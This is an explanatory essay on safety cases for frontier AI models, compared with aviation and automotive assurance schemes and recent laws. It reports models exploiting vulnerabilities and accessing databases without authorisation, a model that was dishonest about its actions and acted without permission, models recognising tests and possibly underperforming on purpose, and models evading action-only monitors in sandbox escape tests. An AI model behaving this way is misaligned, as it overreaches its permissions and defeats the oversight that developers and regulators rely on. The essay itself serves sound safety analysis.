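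In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus to amend both the AI Act and the EU's aviation regulation, partly to reduce the burden on companies (Niestadt, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Positions on the scale

The schemes differ in how much they settle in advance and in what they do about missing requirements.

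| Scheme | Position between prescriptive and outcome-based | Treatment of completeness |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | Mostly prescriptive: fixed objectives, with some choice of means | Calls for complete requirements, a defined ODD and data that cover it |
| FAA issue papers | Outcome-based, mainly through measurement | The system process supplies the requirements; the data must cover all valid inputs |
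| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Mostly prescriptive: objectives vary with assurance level | Validation must show that the requirements are complete |
| ISO 26262 | Mostly prescriptive, with a required safety case | Relies on the hazard analysis and largely assumes a safe intended function |
| ISO 21448 | Mixed: prescribed activities, with risk criteria that the developer justifies | Treats gaps in the specification as hazards and requires a search for unknown scenarios |
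| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mixed, with more weight on argument | The argument must link vehicle safety to requirements on the model and data |
| UL 4600 | Outcome-based, through argument | Lists topics that the safety case must cover and requires monitoring in service |
| Machinery Regulation | Outcome-based law, usually met through detailed standards | Relies on the manufacturer's risk assessment |
| AI Act | Mixed: broad requirements, with standards to supply the detail | Requires risk management and suitably complete data |

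Most of these schemes let an applicant check completeness against a hazard list or a set of operating conditions. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 also require developers to look for omissions after release, and EASA's data recording serves a similar purpose. Cars can provide this information faster than aircraft. Ten thousand cars, each driven an hour a day, log a million hours in 100 days, whereas 50 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, need more than five years.

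## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Unlike a runway camera, which has a single task, a general-purpose AI model can be used for almost any task its users can describe in words. The same model may draft a contract, repair a program and advise someone about a rash. When it works as an agent, it also runs software and uses websites. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, have begun to borrow the safety case from older industries, but they have had to narrow its claims.

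### How the three claims come under strain

Frontier developers have the written record of desired behaviour that Intent requires, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, but these documents consist largely of broad principles. A principle such as honesty is as hard to test as Boeing's requirement that MCAS have no "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft. Partitioning the operating conditions doesn't help much either, because the input can be any text.

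Testers can check Correctness in arithmetic and often in code, but competent assessors will disagree about whether someone should sue a neighbour. Test results also go out of date because users keep finding new uses for a model, so a random sample of last year's conversations may not represent this year's.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a general-purpose model. It covers whatever the written record doesn't require, which is most of what the model can do, because training on a vast range of text produces abilities that nobody specified. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A developer could require the model to help with any lawful task, but most of its abilities would then fall under Correctness instead, and nobody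 could test them all.

Engineers can't fall back on checking the worst possible output, as they could with the drone's five manoeuvres. A model that builds an answer from 100 pieces of text, with 100,000 choices for each, has $10^{500}$ possible answers.

### Arguing about named harms

In published safety cases for general-purpose AI models, the developer names some severe harms and argues that the model is unlikely to cause each one. The developer does not claim that the model does everything it should. An early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk.

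Someone has to choose which harms a safety case for a general-purpose model covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. On that basis, OpenAI tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It set two thresholds, High and Critical, and required safeguards before deploying a model that reached either. By August 2026, OpenAI considered the framework outdated and was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

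A reviewer can examine a safety case about three named harms, but not one about everything a model might do. Aviation safety assessments also start from a list of failure conditions, but an aircraft system must perform its intended function as well as avoid those failures. A safety case about named harms does not cover whether the model performs its intended function.

It also does not cover harms that are not on the list. Maynard calls these orphan risks in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework left out persuasion, which the company said it would handle through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures may work, but the company does not have to justify them in the same argument.

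Frequent small harms are also easy to leave out. Suppose a model holds a billion conversations a day, and one in every ten million leads to a serious injury through bad medical advice. That is 100 injuries a day, or more than 36,000 a year. The harm might still be left off the list, because bad advice is not new and no single case looks like a catastrophe. GE's Innocuity argument also depended on a complete list of failure conditions, though for a system with only two outputs.

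### Three ways to argue that a harm is unlikely

Barrett, Fox and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish inability, control and trustworthiness arguments.

An inability argument claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. The evidence is usually a set of tests on which the model scores below a worrying level. These tests show only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and the argument stops holding as models improve. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

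In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm and claims that safeguards would prevent it. This claim resembles GE's premise that requirements mitigate every failure condition, and it needs evidence that the safeguards work against determined attackers and stay in place. The same summary reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and an argument that relied on the classifier would have had a false premise during those months.

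If the model could cause the harm and the safeguards might fail, the developer has to argue that the model can be trusted not to cause it. The evidence must show how the model would behave when it could misbehave without being caught. Audits for hidden objectives are relevant, but an audit that finds none still leaves considerable doubt.

A developer can use different arguments for different harms, or several arguments for a single harm. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to suffice only for less capable models.

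### A cyber-misuse case with a seven-day deadline

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, the method that combines a positive argument with a search for defeaters, to an inability argument about cyberattacks. They started from a template by Goemans and colleagues. The template's top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two further claims support it, that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

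Testers can't measure a model's skill at attacks that nobody has invented, so the claim about novel attacks relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded it with invented figures:

- The developer detects every novel type of attack within one day.
- It revises the safety case within five days.
- It takes the model offline within one more day.
- No novel attack in the past has caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection.

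Together these are meant to show that a novel attack using the model would cause less than $1 billion in losses. The steps add up to exactly seven days, so the argument must also assume no delay between them. The history also doesn't quite fit the deadline, because it counts losses only from detection and omits whatever the attacker did before that.

The main defeater is that an attack might go undetected. Attackers try to stay hidden, and some vulnerabilities have been open to them for long periods without anyone noticing, so Barrett and colleagues think this doubt would probably be sustained. Another defeater is that managers might not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure, even if a rehearsal had gone well.

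They found it hard to say how much confidence would be enough. DO-178C sets the amount of work for each level of risk, but frontier AI has no equivalent standard, and Assurance 2.0 offers ways to weigh evidence without a pass mark. With illustrative confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for the three steps, and some doubt about the linking premises, confidence in the seven-day deadline came to 20% when they multiplied and zero when they added the doubts. To reach 95%, they would have needed about 99.3% in each of the seven judgements:

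$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

This covers only one small part of the case. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer could make a weaker claim, for instance that the probability of losses above some amount is below some percentage. That claim might deserve more confidence, but someone would still have to choose and justify both numbers.

Assurance 2.0 lets a developer accept a residual doubt after assessing its risk. That risk is hard to assess when the doubt is whether monitoring would catch a kind of attack nobody has seen, because the probability of such an attack and the damage it would cause are both hard to estimate.

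To get repeatable estimates, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small language model play various experts and estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs agreed closely. This agreement shows that the method is consistent, but the estimates could still be wrong, since copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

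The example shows how to structure a safety case but is less useful as a template for today's models. Barrett and colleagues wrote for models with limited cyber abilities, and a developer whose model has reached a Critical threshold can no longer argue that it lacks the relevant capabilities.

### What safety engineers find missing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare this literature with established safety engineering. They mainly criticize frontier safety cases for starting too late. In other industries, engineers develop the case from the start of design until the product is retired, and its findings can change the design. Frontier safety cases are mostly arguments, made once the model exists, that tests have found nothing bad enough to prevent release. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions made throughout their development,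 and tests such as firing birds into them are only part of the argument.

This is a fair description of the inability template. But engine designers can predict the effects of a design decision much better than AI developers can predict the effects of a change in training. Starting the safety case earlier would record the reasons for training decisions and let reviewers challenge them, but it would not make their effects predictable.

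Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases are supposed to let arguments be adapted to each context. Their objection is too strict if approval by argument becomes more routine with experience, as Daw and Holloway expect in aviation. The danger is in fixing standards before anyone knows which arguments are reliable.

### Safety cases enter OpenAI's process

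OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) moves the argument to an earlier stage, proposing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

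According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review when a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another when it moved from there to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet rely fully on a model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. A July incident involving the company Hugging Face had shown that isolation alone was not enough.

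There is some evidence that these reviews affect decisions. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about its actions and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. However, OpenAI still wrote the criteria and judged the results itself.

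### Outside assessors and what they may publish

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

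METR's earlier work with Anthropic shows what this kind of access can achieve. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the sabotage report generally presented its evidence clearly. METR (2026) was more critical of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It doubted the survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

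In August, Anthropic published another risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

METR then spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to AI. It had also seen a private version of the August report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

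The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic's was for how much AI assistance speeds up research, whereas METR's compared rates of improvement at different times. METR's estimate was also uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The stronger evidence is METR's judgement after comparing the public report with the private material, a comparison outsiders can't repeat.

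Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that had most influenced METR. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate AI development too. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can still see only part of the argument for the conclusion.

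A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's doubt in May therefore concerned an important question. But an assessor like METR can only persuade and has no power comparable to the FAA's authority to refuse to certify an aircraft.

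### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a runway detector, a language model may recognise that a test scenario is artificial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reports more signs than before that the model recognised it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but these scores are weaker evidence if it recognised more of the tests.

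Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, but might not otherwise. If it passes all 30,000 trials but recognises 90% of them as tests, only the other 3,000 are evidence about ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

More trials can compensate if recognition is random, but not if every trial has the same telltale feature. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that the model has a harmful tendency, and thinks there is an 80% chance that such a model would recognise the whole set. However many trials it passes, the chance that it has the tendency remains at least

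$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90} \approx 8\%$$

Inability arguments have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might deliberately do badly.

Developers look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes before answering. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that this evidence is deteriorating. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A developer who sees fewer signs of recognition therefore can't be sure that recognition has become less common.

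Observing real work avoids the problem of artificial tests, and OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. But when AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. The models were following instructions, so this shows that they can evade the monitor, not that they would do so unprompted, but it still weakens a safety argument that relies on such a monitor. AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

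### What the laws prescribe

Laws for frontier models mostly require the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They let the developer choose most of the methods and the acceptable level of risk.

| Law | Main duties or powers | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | A managed process |
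| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | A managed process |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | A managed process that outsiders check |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers manage systemic risks; the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers | A managed process, with a power to examine the product |

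The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the reporting deadlines in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits. The deadlines are prescriptive, but they apply only after something has gone wrong.

None of these laws sets an outcome comparable to the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures, and none requires approval before release. A developer could comply by following a weak framework. Audits help much more if auditors may judge whether the framework is adequate than if they only check that the developer followed it. The EU comes closest to outcome-based regulation because the Commission can test the model itself, although it has no agreed pass mark.

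Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". They defend it by arguing that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to settle on good rules now, while developers hold much of the expertise and can be made to disclose evidence for later policy. This is a good argument against writing an equivalent of DO-178C today. But the approach works only if governments can check the evidence they receive, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

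The laws may also converge in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, so the company can use one process for both. Common methods could come from AISI, which offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help develop best practice without seeking to impose it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body for early 2027. Until such methods exist, whether outsiders can challenge a framework depends largely on how much detail regulators require. An outsider can look for defeaters if the framework has to state its claims, evidence and assumptions, but will find little to challenge if it only lists intentions.
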